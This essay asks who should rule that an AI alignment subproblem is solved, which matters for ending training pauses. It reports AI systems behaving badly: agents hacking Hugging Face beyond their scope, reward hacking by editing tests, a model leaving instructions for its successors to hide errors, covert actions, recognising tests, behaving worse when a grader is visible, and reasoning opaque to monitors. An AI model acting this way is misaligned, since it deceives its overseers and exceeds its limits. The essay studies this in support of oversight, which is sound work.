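# Who decides that an alignment research subproblem has been solved

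## What is being judged, and why nobody holds the job

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. It is most pressing in frontier AI training, which uses enormous amounts of computation and data to produce the most capable general-purpose models. A model's behaviour comes from this training, not from code that engineers write line by line, and it does not always turn out as they hoped. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes the output of one agent, which acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but justified continuing on the grounds that the task was impossible and the other agents were doing it.

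Alignment is too big to judge as a whole, so researchers divide it into subproblems, which are named parts that people can work on and judge separately. One is reward hacking, in which a model trained to earn a score may learn to earn it without doing the work, as when a coding model edits the tests that its program ought to pass. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a game-playing agent that always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training may keep running to that end after someone has moved the coin. Researchers disagree about how close alignment as a whole is to being solved. Großmann thinks no general solution is available, but he grants that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. A judge could hope to rule on a claim of roughly that scope.

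The judgment matters because several proposals would halt frontier training and restart it later. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects superintelligent AI built by anything like current methods to end in human extinction, and calls for a worldwide moratorium "for as long as necessary". In a passage that Großmann quotes, it says the moratorium should end when "the alignment problem has been solved". Under *Coordinated Pausing*, developers stop together when a model fails a set of safety tests and may resume "if certain safety thresholds are reached". The scheme's five-step outline does not say who decides whether they have been reached. Draft treaties, including *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), contain similar resumption conditions, which are requirements that somebody must meet before restricted training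 may continue. How such a pause would end has received little attention, as Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, because authors naturally started with the restrictions.

### Four jobs that look like one

Somebody has to do four things between a research result and a restarted training run. Producing the evidence means running the experiments or writing the proof. Checking it means rerunning the work, looking for errors and trying to make the method fail. Ruling means saying yes or no to a stated claim. The adjudicator is the person or body whose ruling the others have agreed to accept, and that ruling, called the verdict, has a scope and an expiry date. Deciding means settling whether training restarts, at what scale and under which safeguards.

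People most often confuse checking with ruling. An evaluator who reports that a method failed in three of ten thousand trials has checked the method, but may have no authority to rule on whether three failures are few enough. Ruling is also different from deciding what to do. A ruling on reward hacking doesn't settle any other subproblem, and a government may have reasons unrelated to the science for keeping or lifting a pause.

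Product certifiers have already had to draw these lines. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, treats the evaluation, the review of the evaluation and the certification decision as distinct steps. It also bars the staff of a separate company that makes the product from taking part in the decision, according to a clause cited by European Accreditation (2021), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies. In answer to an earlier query, European Accreditation (2019) said that someone who had observed an audit could normally review the audit report afterwards, but not if they had offered the audit team any opinion, because they were then no longer an observer.

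In a hypothetical case, a developer of coding models called Larkfield is under a training pause that ends only when reward hacking is solved. Its safety team devises a new training method and tests the resulting model on 10,000 coding tasks where cheating would be easy. The model cheats on three. A second Larkfield team reruns the tests and gets the same count, the chief scientist announces that the company has met the condition, and the board restarts training. Larkfield has held all four roles. Even if everyone involved was honest, its announcement is a self-declaration, meaning a developer's own statement that it has solved a problem or met a safety condition.

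Suppose instead that Larkfield only produces the evidence. An outside evaluator reruns the tests, adds 2,000 tasks that Larkfield has never seen, and finds that the model cheats on 40 of them, more than sixty times the original rate. A panel that all parties accepted in advance rules that the method works only on tasks resembling those used in training, and that the verdict expires in a year. A regulator reads the verdict and keeps the pause in place, although Larkfield's board had been ready to build on the same model.

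Real arrangements are closer to Larkfield's board. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and find no structure connecting them. Companies build and decide, while independent evaluators can look and warn. As far as they could tell in October 2026, no laboratory had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything. Their list does not include ruling as a separate role, which is fair as a description of the present, since nobody holds that role.

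### A question on a forum

Someone who had prototyped an AI shutdown mechanism with a potentially hazardous step once asked on a public forum who determines whether an alignment proposal is the solution. The person who gave the fullest answer replied that no one is legally responsible for this in the way that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is for drugs. The respondent hoped that Britain's AI task force might grow into the role. Failing that, the respondent thought the safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would surely feel obliged to examine any plan that survived a first look. The respondent ruled out the forum because a finding of "do not launch" means nothing from people with no power to act on it. The respondent also asked whether the questioner wanted a trusted arbiter, competent evaluators, or somebody to blame if things went wrong. Ideally one body would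 fill all three roles, but there is no guarantee that one will.

The questioner, who did not live in Britain, was left with nowhere to send the prototype. The respondent acknowledged not working in AI safety, but the answer has held up. In a July 2026 letter reported by Fortune (2026), employees of AI laboratories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

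### Why the usual ways of accepting a result do not help

In peer review, a few reviewers decide whether a paper is sound and interesting enough to publish, and a journal can properly publish two papers that contradict each other. If a researcher demonstrated a solution and sent it for peer review, as the questioner had supposed, nobody in that process would declare the problem solved. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares waiting for the paper that solves alignment to waiting for one called "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability". The comparison is stronger for alignment as a whole than for a subproblem, where one paper might well contain the decisive result, though somebody would still have to rule on it. As the questioner had spotted, open publication also carries the risk that the same techniques will help others build more capable systems, which a pause exists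 to prevent.

Replication takes time and access. Outsiders cannot rerun an experiment on a model that its developer does not share. Even insiders can be slow to understand what they see. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. Those engineers had the access that an outside replicator would lack, though a single incident does not show how long a replication takes.

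Patience does not remove every obstacle, either. The essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* compares laboratory tests of a powerful AI to making a man mock-dictator of a town to learn how he would run a country. He knows that the townspeople can still throw him out, so even ten faithful repetitions of the experiment would show only how he runs a town when he can be removed.

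In a mature science, the experts eventually agree, and officials can follow them. The same essay describes how that could happen during a halt, though its author does not expect it. Several teams could each explain in detail how existing models work and offer rival theories about larger ones, and officials would license the most promising. More likely, one group would point to how seldom its model says anything offensive, another to tests that found no ability to deceive, and a third to a plan for AIs to inform on one another, and officials could not tell a real solution from a false one. The people who want to race ahead have money and status, and a regulator would find it hard to keep refusing them without knowing what an acceptable answer would look like. This is a prediction with no data behind it, but anyone designing the job should still assume that the pressure is real, because nothing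 in the ordinary working of the field would offset it.

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so the agency has to rule on every drug a company wants to sell. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation, which combines a required minimum of experiments with a government licence that depends at least partly on them. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* points out that, besides keeping bad drugs off the market, this forces firms to pay for research and documentation from which everyone else learns how the drugs work. AI firms have the opposite incentives, and no authority has a comparable duty to rule on an alignment claim. Giving a new agency the FDA's rules might not fix that, since Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation would fit frontier AI badly if applied simplistically. Researchers have no agreed way to assess a model's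 goals that is equivalent to counting the patients who recovered in a drug trial.

### Two ways to be wrong

False acceptance is ruling that an unsolved problem is solved, and false rejection is ruling that a solved problem is unsolved.

During a pause, a false acceptance lets training resume using a method that does not work. The worst outcome is what Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, calls loss of control, in which AI systems that neither users nor designers meant to seek power become the dominant actors on the planet. That outcome cannot be reversed. A milder outcome is a flawed model and an ended pause that governments may not be able to restore. In the forum thread *Fake alignment solutions*, someone asks whether a bad proposal could be indistinguishable from a true solution even to very clever people. A reply calls "can't see how it fails" a poor bar, and asks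 for a positive case that the method works and another that, if everyone has missed something, the failure will be recoverable.

A false rejection prolongs the pause and forgoes whatever good the technology would have done, which is why, in Finke's account, most proposals to limit AI envisage an end to the limits. The lost benefits include the help that safe and very capable AI could give with making later systems safe. Carlsmith calls these transition benefits and cares about them most. A false rejection also weakens the pause, because a state that believes the adjudicator will never approve a solution has a reason to withdraw or cheat, especially if a country outside the agreement is catching up. And a judge who demands proof before permitting any stronger system may be demanding evidence that only the stronger system could supply. A commenter on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to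 alignment strategies* made a similar point about the Wright brothers, who solved the problem of control once their glider flew well enough to let them.

A later ruling can undo a false rejection, though only after a delay, while the worst false acceptance may leave nobody able to undo it. Carlsmith would accordingly give up the benefits if safety required it. This favours a cautious judge, but the more problems a pause names, the more likely caution is to prolong it wrongly. If a pause names five problems, all truly solved, and the adjudicator wrongly rejects each with a probability of 10 per cent, all five pass with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. The pause wrongly continues the other 41 per cent of the time. If instead two of the five are unsolved and the adjudicator wrongly accepts an unsolved problem 10 per cent of the time, it accepts both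 only 1 per cent of the time. A long list therefore protects against false acceptance but makes false rejection more likely. The 1 per cent figure is probably too low, since a judge who lacks the right test for one claim may well lack it for the next.

Interested parties will push towards both errors. Finke expects firms with money at stake to try to meet the condition whatever its intent, and notes that others may spend resources to keep the restrictions after safe development has become possible.

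### Who might do it

People repeatedly propose six kinds of judge. The developer has the model, the data and the staff who understand them, but also the strongest incentive to say the problem is solved. Outside evaluators test other people's models, and some, called embedded evaluators, work inside the developer with access to its internal models, data and staff. An expert panel would hear the evidence and give a collective opinion, if its members could agree on one. Governments could test a claim through their safety institutes and enforce a ruling through their regulators and courts. A prize committee publishes its criteria in advance and pays whoever it decides has met them. In a public challenge, a sponsor invites anyone to try to break the claimed solution, usually for a reward, and the claim stands until someone succeeds.

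## Turning a research problem into a question that can be ruled on

The wording of a question largely determines who can answer it. Suppose a pause ends when "reward hacking is solved". A mathematician could take that to mean a proof that no model trained by a certain method will ever cheat. A test engineer could take it to mean that models rarely cheat on some set of tasks, and a forecaster could take it to mean that cheating is now unlikely to cause a disaster. Someone qualified to judge one of these claims may not be qualified to judge the others.

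The mathematician's reading would leave the least to opinion if anyone could write it down. In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2022) imagines a formal theory in which every statement about a system's alignment is either true or false, so a proof-checking program could make the ruling. He says no such theory exists. Even if it did, the theorem for a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would take up at least 175 gigabytes and have to cover about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. For now, a resumption condition needs a question that people can answer by testing and judgment.

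### Two questions for a council

Finke imagines that the states in an agreement appoint a council of AI safety experts and relax the limits on training when the council approves. What remains open is what to ask it. One option is a forecast of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the next 25 years. The council would compare the risk with and without the agreement, and the agreement would end once it no longer made much difference. (Finke's text has the agreement end if the risk is substantially lower with it in place. That must be a slip, since it would be the best reason for keeping the agreement, and nobody should copy the sentence into a treaty.)

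States might not accept such a council. One government may worry most about mass unemployment while the council worries about rogue AI systems, and the states together may be more or less cautious than the experts. Finke expects them to see the council as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less likely to join. Also, nobody could tell whether a 25-year forecast was right in time to correct the council.

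The other option is for the council to judge solutions to a fixed list of problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The states would argue about which risks matter while writing the list, and the council would rule only on whether a solution worked. Finke sketches three possible entries without recommending any, and thinks none would be enough alone. The first is to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, which many developers treat as intractable. The second is to build a capable model whose outputs people can explain completely in terms of intelligible concepts inside it, though researchers have not agreed on a precise version of this problem. The third is to build a capable model that produces nothing harmful when people attack it.

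The attack test shows how much a ruling depends on the wording of the question. In an experiment by Zou and colleagues (2025) that Finke describes, testers spent a fixed time trying to make a system produce harmful content on ten test cases. Over a combined 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded on all ten, although testers succeeded on many individual cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to anyone, within five days several people found strategies that worked on all ten. A council that had asked whether any tester could beat all ten cases would have said no after the closed test and yes after the open one. If it had asked whether the system ever produced harmful content, the closed test would have been enough for it to answer yes.

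Finke would judge any condition for relaxing the limits by its accuracy, its verifiability, how much sovereignty it leaves to the states, and whether it has a precedent. A condition is accurate if it is met only when the risks really have fallen, even if interested parties try to game it. It is verifiable if everyone can tell unambiguously when it has been met. Accuracy and verifiability generally trade off, because research progress is hard to establish unambiguously. A fixed expiry date rates high for verifiability and low for accuracy, because everyone can tell when the date has passed but it has no connection with the risk. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness rates high for accuracy but only medium for verifiability.

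He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and less frightened governments would presumably care more about verifiability. These are one author's qualitative ratings, but anyone who drafts an entry for the list will have to trade accuracy against verifiability. "Solve reward hacking" is close to what people want but impossible to verify, and each detail that makes it easier to verify also narrows it.

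### What a claim has to state

People who write safety cases have faced the same difficulty. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) want developers to describe the system and its setting, then break down "won't cause a catastrophe" into outcomes specific enough to argue about, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaving the server. Developers must also justify their assumptions, for instance that companies with permission to retrain the model will obey the terms of service.

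A ruling has to withstand challenges from people who wanted a different one. Before anyone rules, the claim should therefore specify the class of models, the capability range, the operating conditions, the admissible evidence, who bears the burden of proof, the possible verdicts and the date the ruling expires.

The class of models matters because a method can work on one kind of model and do nothing for another. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes how Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 study how a weak model can train a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The Claude copies reached 0.97 in five more days, using small open models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. When Anthropic tried the best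 method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its production models, the improvement was not statistically significant. If the question had not named a class of models, an adjudicator who had seen only the results on small models could easily have ruled the problem solved.

The question also needs to specify how capable the models it covers are, since a model may behave well only because it cannot yet do the bad thing. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for hidden misbehaviour, studied scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They considered the models they used, o3 and o4-mini, incapable of full-blown schemes, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. They therefore measured smaller covert actions, such as lying and withholding information. A low rate of these actions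 in such models is only weak evidence about how a model capable of full-blown schemes would behave.

A change in operating conditions can reverse a result. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment (August 2026) in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet, but it would do such things when the prompt said that someone would grade it and a grader was clearly visible. This case is extreme, but evaluators have the same worry about ordinary tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says it is very difficult to get results that tell us much outside the specific settings tested. *Emerging trends in AI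 agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, adds that an agent that does well in the laboratory may disappoint when people use it for real work.

For each kind of evidence, the parties should ask how likely a dangerous model would be to produce it. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist describes reading Anthropic's report on testing Claude 4 Opus and repeatedly wondering whether a deceptive model would have produced the same observations. Suppose a trustworthy model passes a set of tests 99 per cent of the time, and a scheming model that recognises tests passes 90 per cent of the time. A judge who starts at even odds and sees a pass should then believe the model is trustworthy with probability 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52 per cent, only slightly above the initial 50 per cent.

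When the evidence is thin, the ruling depends on who bears the burden of proof. In July 2026 Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to the summary in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, found no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. The model passes if objectors bear the burden, but if the developer bears it, the finding settles very little, since failing to find higher risk does not establish low risk and the comparison models may be unsafe too. During a pause, whoever claims the solution should bear the burden, because the worst false acceptances cannot be undone.

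An adjudicator also needs more verdicts than yes and no. "Accepted" means the claim holds as worded. "Accepted within limits" means it holds for a narrower class of models or conditions. "Not shown" means the evidence does not settle the claim, so the claimant can come back with better evidence. "Refuted" means someone has found a counterexample or a fatal flaw, so the claimant has to change the method or the claim. Without "not shown", an adjudicator with thin evidence has to either accept the method or call it a failure, which could end a useful line of research.

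The verdict should expire on a fixed date, or earlier if anyone trains the model further. In the study by OpenAI and Apollo, researchers gave a model safety training and then trained it only for performance, and its deceptive actions increased again.

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer whose model cheated on three coding tasks in 10,000, could now claim, for example, that after the new training, models of its present design cheat on fewer than one task in 1,000, whether or not they can see a grader. The claim would cover only models that score up to an agreed level on a coding benchmark. An outside evaluator picks the tasks, only the evaluator's results count, and Larkfield bears the burden of proof. The verdict lapses after a year or once Larkfield does any further training. The 40 cheats the evaluator found in 2,000 tasks, or 20 in 1,000, would refute the claim as worded. The panel could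 still accept it, but only for tasks like those used in training.

### Four claims about subversion

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed building evaluations around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. In autumn 2026, Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) then set out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue developing frontier AI safely. All four concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control mechanisms. In November, Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people from Apollo would spend four months inside OpenAI, with restricted access, examining these claims. Their job is to check the claims, but it is useful to ask how an adjudicator would rule on them.

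The wording had already shifted by then. In October, Apollo wanted strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion. In OpenAI's version, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), evaluations and red teaming "do not elicit subversion". This replaces a claim about the model's disposition with one about what happened in some tests. Likewise, subversive reasoning that "would be detected" became reasoning that "would be detectable", which it could be even if nobody was looking. Apollo's November announcement uses similarly narrow wording. The narrower claims are easier to verify but less informative, as Finke's trade-off would predict.

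One claim is that training did not incentivise subversion. Training records could refute it if they contained episodes in which a model earned a higher reward by disabling a monitor or deceiving a grader. Apollo Research would examine saved intermediate versions of the model, its recorded attempts at training tasks, the reward signals, the datasets and the developer's response to warning signs. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. A judge would still have to find out whether the training rewarded those instructions, which the finding does not establish.

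Even flawless records would not show that the model has no tendency to subvert, because training can produce traits that nobody rewarded. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Whoever judges this claim must be able to read reward code and training data, so the judge has to be an embedded evaluator with engineers on the team or the developer's own staff. A panel working from a summary could rule on what "incentivise" means but not on whether it happened.

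A single reproducible test in which the model subverts its controls would refute the claim about evaluations and red teaming. A clean result is much harder to interpret. The 2025 study used 26 test setups, and special training cut o3's covert actions from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent. However, the models often reasoned that they were being tested, and covert actions rose when researchers removed that awareness from the written reasoning and fell when they added it. In another part of the study, researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotage and then tried to train it away. The sabotage stopped but came back under adversarial prompts.

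We still don't know how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, or when the attackers are better. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also objects to testing only the final version before release, since some of the worst risks may arise in internal use long before then. "Strong" evaluations also need to be defined in terms of hours, tools and access before anyone starts. Skilled attackers who had no part in training the model are qualified to judge the narrow version of the claim. Apollo's October version also requires an inference from test behaviour to disposition, which a panel of researchers would be better placed to judge.

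One logged attempt would refute the claim that models never attempted subversion during internal use, but somebody must first decide what counts as an attempt. OpenAI took an internal model offline to build new safeguards, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, describes the underlying fault as a readiness to get around instructions and restrictions to finish the assigned task. A definition that covers any evasion of a control would include this behavior, while one that requires a hostile aim might not. A developer could also argue that the attack on Hugging Face did not occur during internal use because it happened during an evaluation.

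A search that finds nothing does not establish "never" unless it covers everything. If a judge reads 10,000 sessions chosen at random from ten million and finds no attempt, the judge can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to 3,000 attempts, and it assumes that the judge would recognise one. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Ruling on this claim requires an investigator who can obtain complete logs and find out what the company did not log. A government inspector with power to demand records might do this better than an alignment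 researcher.

A year with no detected subversion is little evidence for the claim that subversive reasoning would be detectable, because there may have been none to detect. A judge could refute the claim by finding a subversive act whose written reasoning looked innocent, or by having someone build a subversive model that the monitors then miss. The Decoder reports that some models in the 2025 study took covert actions while correctly citing the rules against them, and that some of their reasoning used opaque vocabulary. Monitors that pass such tests might still miss kinds of reasoning that nobody thought to plant, including any that a model never writes down. In 2024 Apollo Research judged that no technique for reading a model's internals was robust enough to support a safety case if models learned to scheme illegibly. Ruling on the claim takes a specialist in monitoring and model internals,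 with the deeper access that Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls for. If judges look for subversion by reading what models write, a ruling against this claim would also change clean results in testing and internal use to "not shown".

### How far a verdict can reach

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no procedure an adjudicator might use to certify alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system. A complete one never rejects an aligned system, and its certificate covers every possible input. A tractable one finishes in time polynomial in the size of the model. Any two are possible together. Always answering "aligned" is complete and tractable, though worthless. Exact solvers can be sound and complete for simple properties of bounded networks, but their running time may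 grow exponentially. Other tools are sound and tractable but certify only a bounded region of inputs.

The argument makes two main assumptions. The first is that the class of models can compute any computable function over bounded inputs. The second is that alignment concerns behaviour on all inputs, so that for any finite set of tests there are two models that answer identically although only one is aligned. Agarwal derives a computational barrier from the first assumption. Checking even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For models that can run any program, no method always gets the right answer, however long it takes. Agarwal grants that this stronger result does not strictly apply to deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite precision.

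The other barrier is statistical, as a toy example shows. A model receives a number between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if the number is above its threshold, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Models with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a judge who asks nothing there cannot tell them apart. Any n questions leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the cutoff for alignment falls in the middle of that gap, a sound judge has to reject every model whose threshold lies in the gap, including the aligned half, which is at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. With nine questions at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the judge would have to reject every aligned model.

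The example also shows some limits of the argument. A judge who knew the pass mark could ask about 0.05 and settle nearly every case with one question, although with a real model nobody knows which question that is. The proof also assumes the judge can only question the model. A judge who could read its one parameter would see the answer directly, so the statistical barrier, as proved, applies only to judges without access to the internals. Judges with access still face the computational barrier, which alone rules out having all three properties. But that barrier concerns the worst case across a whole class of models, and an adjudicator may have only one model to rule on.

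The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher. It uses established results, as Agarwal says, and the new part is how it combines them. A treaty clause could not safely rest on it alone, but its practical implication is reasonable. An adjudicator who has to avoid false acceptance and still report within months must give up generality. For an open-ended claim, the best verdict available will usually be "accepted within limits", and some methods that work will not be accepted at all.

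This problem affects some of Apollo's claims more than others. A judge with enough time and access could in principle settle whether training rewarded subversion and whether a model attempted it between two dates, because the relevant records are finite. The other claims, that a model has a propensity to subvert its developers or that monitors would catch reasoning nobody has seen yet, concern an unlimited range of situations. OpenAI's wording of the evaluation claim avoids this difficulty by covering only the tests. A judge could accept that claim and still not know whether the model would subvert its developers outside them.

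## When the developer declares its own problem solved

Outside assessors will examine Apollo's four claims, but so far companies have usually judged their own safety claims, under rules they wrote themselves. Nobody at these companies is close to declaring the whole of alignment solved. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has said the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Companies do declare that particular models are safe enough to train, use or sell. A company that declared reward hacking solved would probably judge that claim itself too.

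### The chief executive decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy on severe risks. Staff test a model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, OpenAI also compiles a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the reports and can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or find the safeguards insufficient.

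The panel only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and also appoints the panel's members and chair. Members serve for one year and need reappointment to stay on. Leadership can also decide without the panel, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. The board can reverse a decision, but a reversal may come too late if the decision was to start a dangerous training run.

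One claim OpenAI may rely on is that a model applies human values consistently in new settings and has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming. That is close to a claim about an alignment subproblem. When OpenAI selects each safeguard, it also chooses how to measure it and what score is good enough.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the law in California and the European Union. Announcing it in May, OpenAI (2026) said its older framework remained the foundation. The new framework requires OpenAI to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. This requirement comes close to an expiry clause, and other developers could usefully copy it. OpenAI may consult outside experts but doesn't have to. Its risk levels for loss of control, the category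 nearest to alignment, are still "exploratory", except where they concern AI that improves itself.

In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system. A safety case for training is harder to write, because the model does not exist yet and much of the evidence has to come from earlier models and runs. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.

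Under the guidelines, staff can dissent through pre-mortems, in which they imagine how a run could go wrong. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist then approve the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz would add the board and some technical staff to the approvers, so that the approvals do not all come from one level of management.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The Preparedness Framework had made that panel responsible for assessing the safeguards of every deployment the framework covers. The word "may" could be loose drafting or a sign that the panel now does less, and anyone asked to rely on an OpenAI declaration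 should find out which.

### Anthropic's report on its own models

Anthropic works under a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and publishes Risk Reports. Under version 3.0 of the policy, reviewers' feedback goes to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who give final approval, according to Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission, then receive the approved report and the feedback, but this does not in itself give them a vote on the report. Anthropic has since changed how it governs and reviews these reports, and it lists the changes in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

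The misalignment part of the August report is built from eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", which roughly means seriously bad goals that show up everywhere and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four arguments for this claim. It argues that its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each make such misalignment unlikely, and that its experience with adversarially designed training processes and its examination of how it actually trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

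The conclusion is stronger than any of the four arguments, which is reasonable only if they are largely independent. Suppose a judge starts at even odds and thinks each argument triples the odds that the model is sound. If the arguments are independent, the odds rise to 81 to 1, and the chance of hidden misalignment falls to about 1.2 per cent. But if all four depend on the same assumption, such as that models behave the same way when nobody is testing them, together they may provide little more evidence than one. The odds would then be about 3 to 1, and the chance of hidden misalignment about 25 per cent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

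This claim matters a great deal because Anthropic thinks that if such misalignment did exist, catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An outside judge should therefore spend much of their time finding out how much the four arguments overlap. The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. A favourable review is weak evidence, since a model with hidden bad goals would probably give one too, but specific objections from Claude could still be worth following up. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

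### Ten out of ten

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research themselves) had mitigated all ten alignment failures they were assigned. Mitigating a failure can mean anything from halving it to eliminating it, so a judge would first ask how much of each failure remained. It also matters who chose the ten failures and whether the automated researchers could see the tests that scored their work. The obvious next step is for an outsider to pick an eleventh failure, keep it secret until the methods are final, and then test the methods on it. The judge would also want results on a production model, where a method found by nine copies of Claude had failed to carry over.

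Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a smaller example in more detail. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, by 1 January 2027. The method had to match or beat the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic built an automated system, compared its findings with the bounty's and declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026. The goal concerns misuse, not alignment, but a developer could handle an alignment claim the same way.

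Anthropic did several things well. It published the goal and deadline in advance, said it had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and kept the original wording online afterwards. It also measured itself against people outside the company. But the same company wrote the definition, built the system and judged the result.

The definition also left room for judgment. Anthropic said it would assess whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the bounty. Suppose the automated system finds 60 jailbreaks and the bounty finds 50, with 20 in common. The system found more but missed 30 that outsiders found. Whether that counts as success depends on how serious the 30 are and who rates them. The goal also covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic describes used bounties on its biological weapons classifiers, the filters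 meant to block requests about those weapons.

An outside judge would need both lists of findings, the severity ratings, and a record of whether the builders had seen the bounty's results while still improving the system. A cleaner test would be to freeze the system, run a new bounty, and count how many of the new jailbreaks the system had already found. A perfect score would show that Anthropic had become good at attacking the classifiers, but they could still be unsafe.

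Other self-assessments are broader still. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses its progress under five headings. The first, "The technical problems of AI safety are solved", is a goal rather than a claim of success, but it is far too broad for anyone to judge whether it has been met.

### Why anyone would let the developer judge

The developer sees things that outsiders can't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that began to fail in new ways when staff used it for real work. OpenAI's usual pre-deployment tests had not captured these failures. The company paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access. An evaluator who saw only the finished model would probably have learned of the problem later, if at all. The people who trained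 a model also tend to know best where it is weak, and they can act without waiting for a panel to meet.

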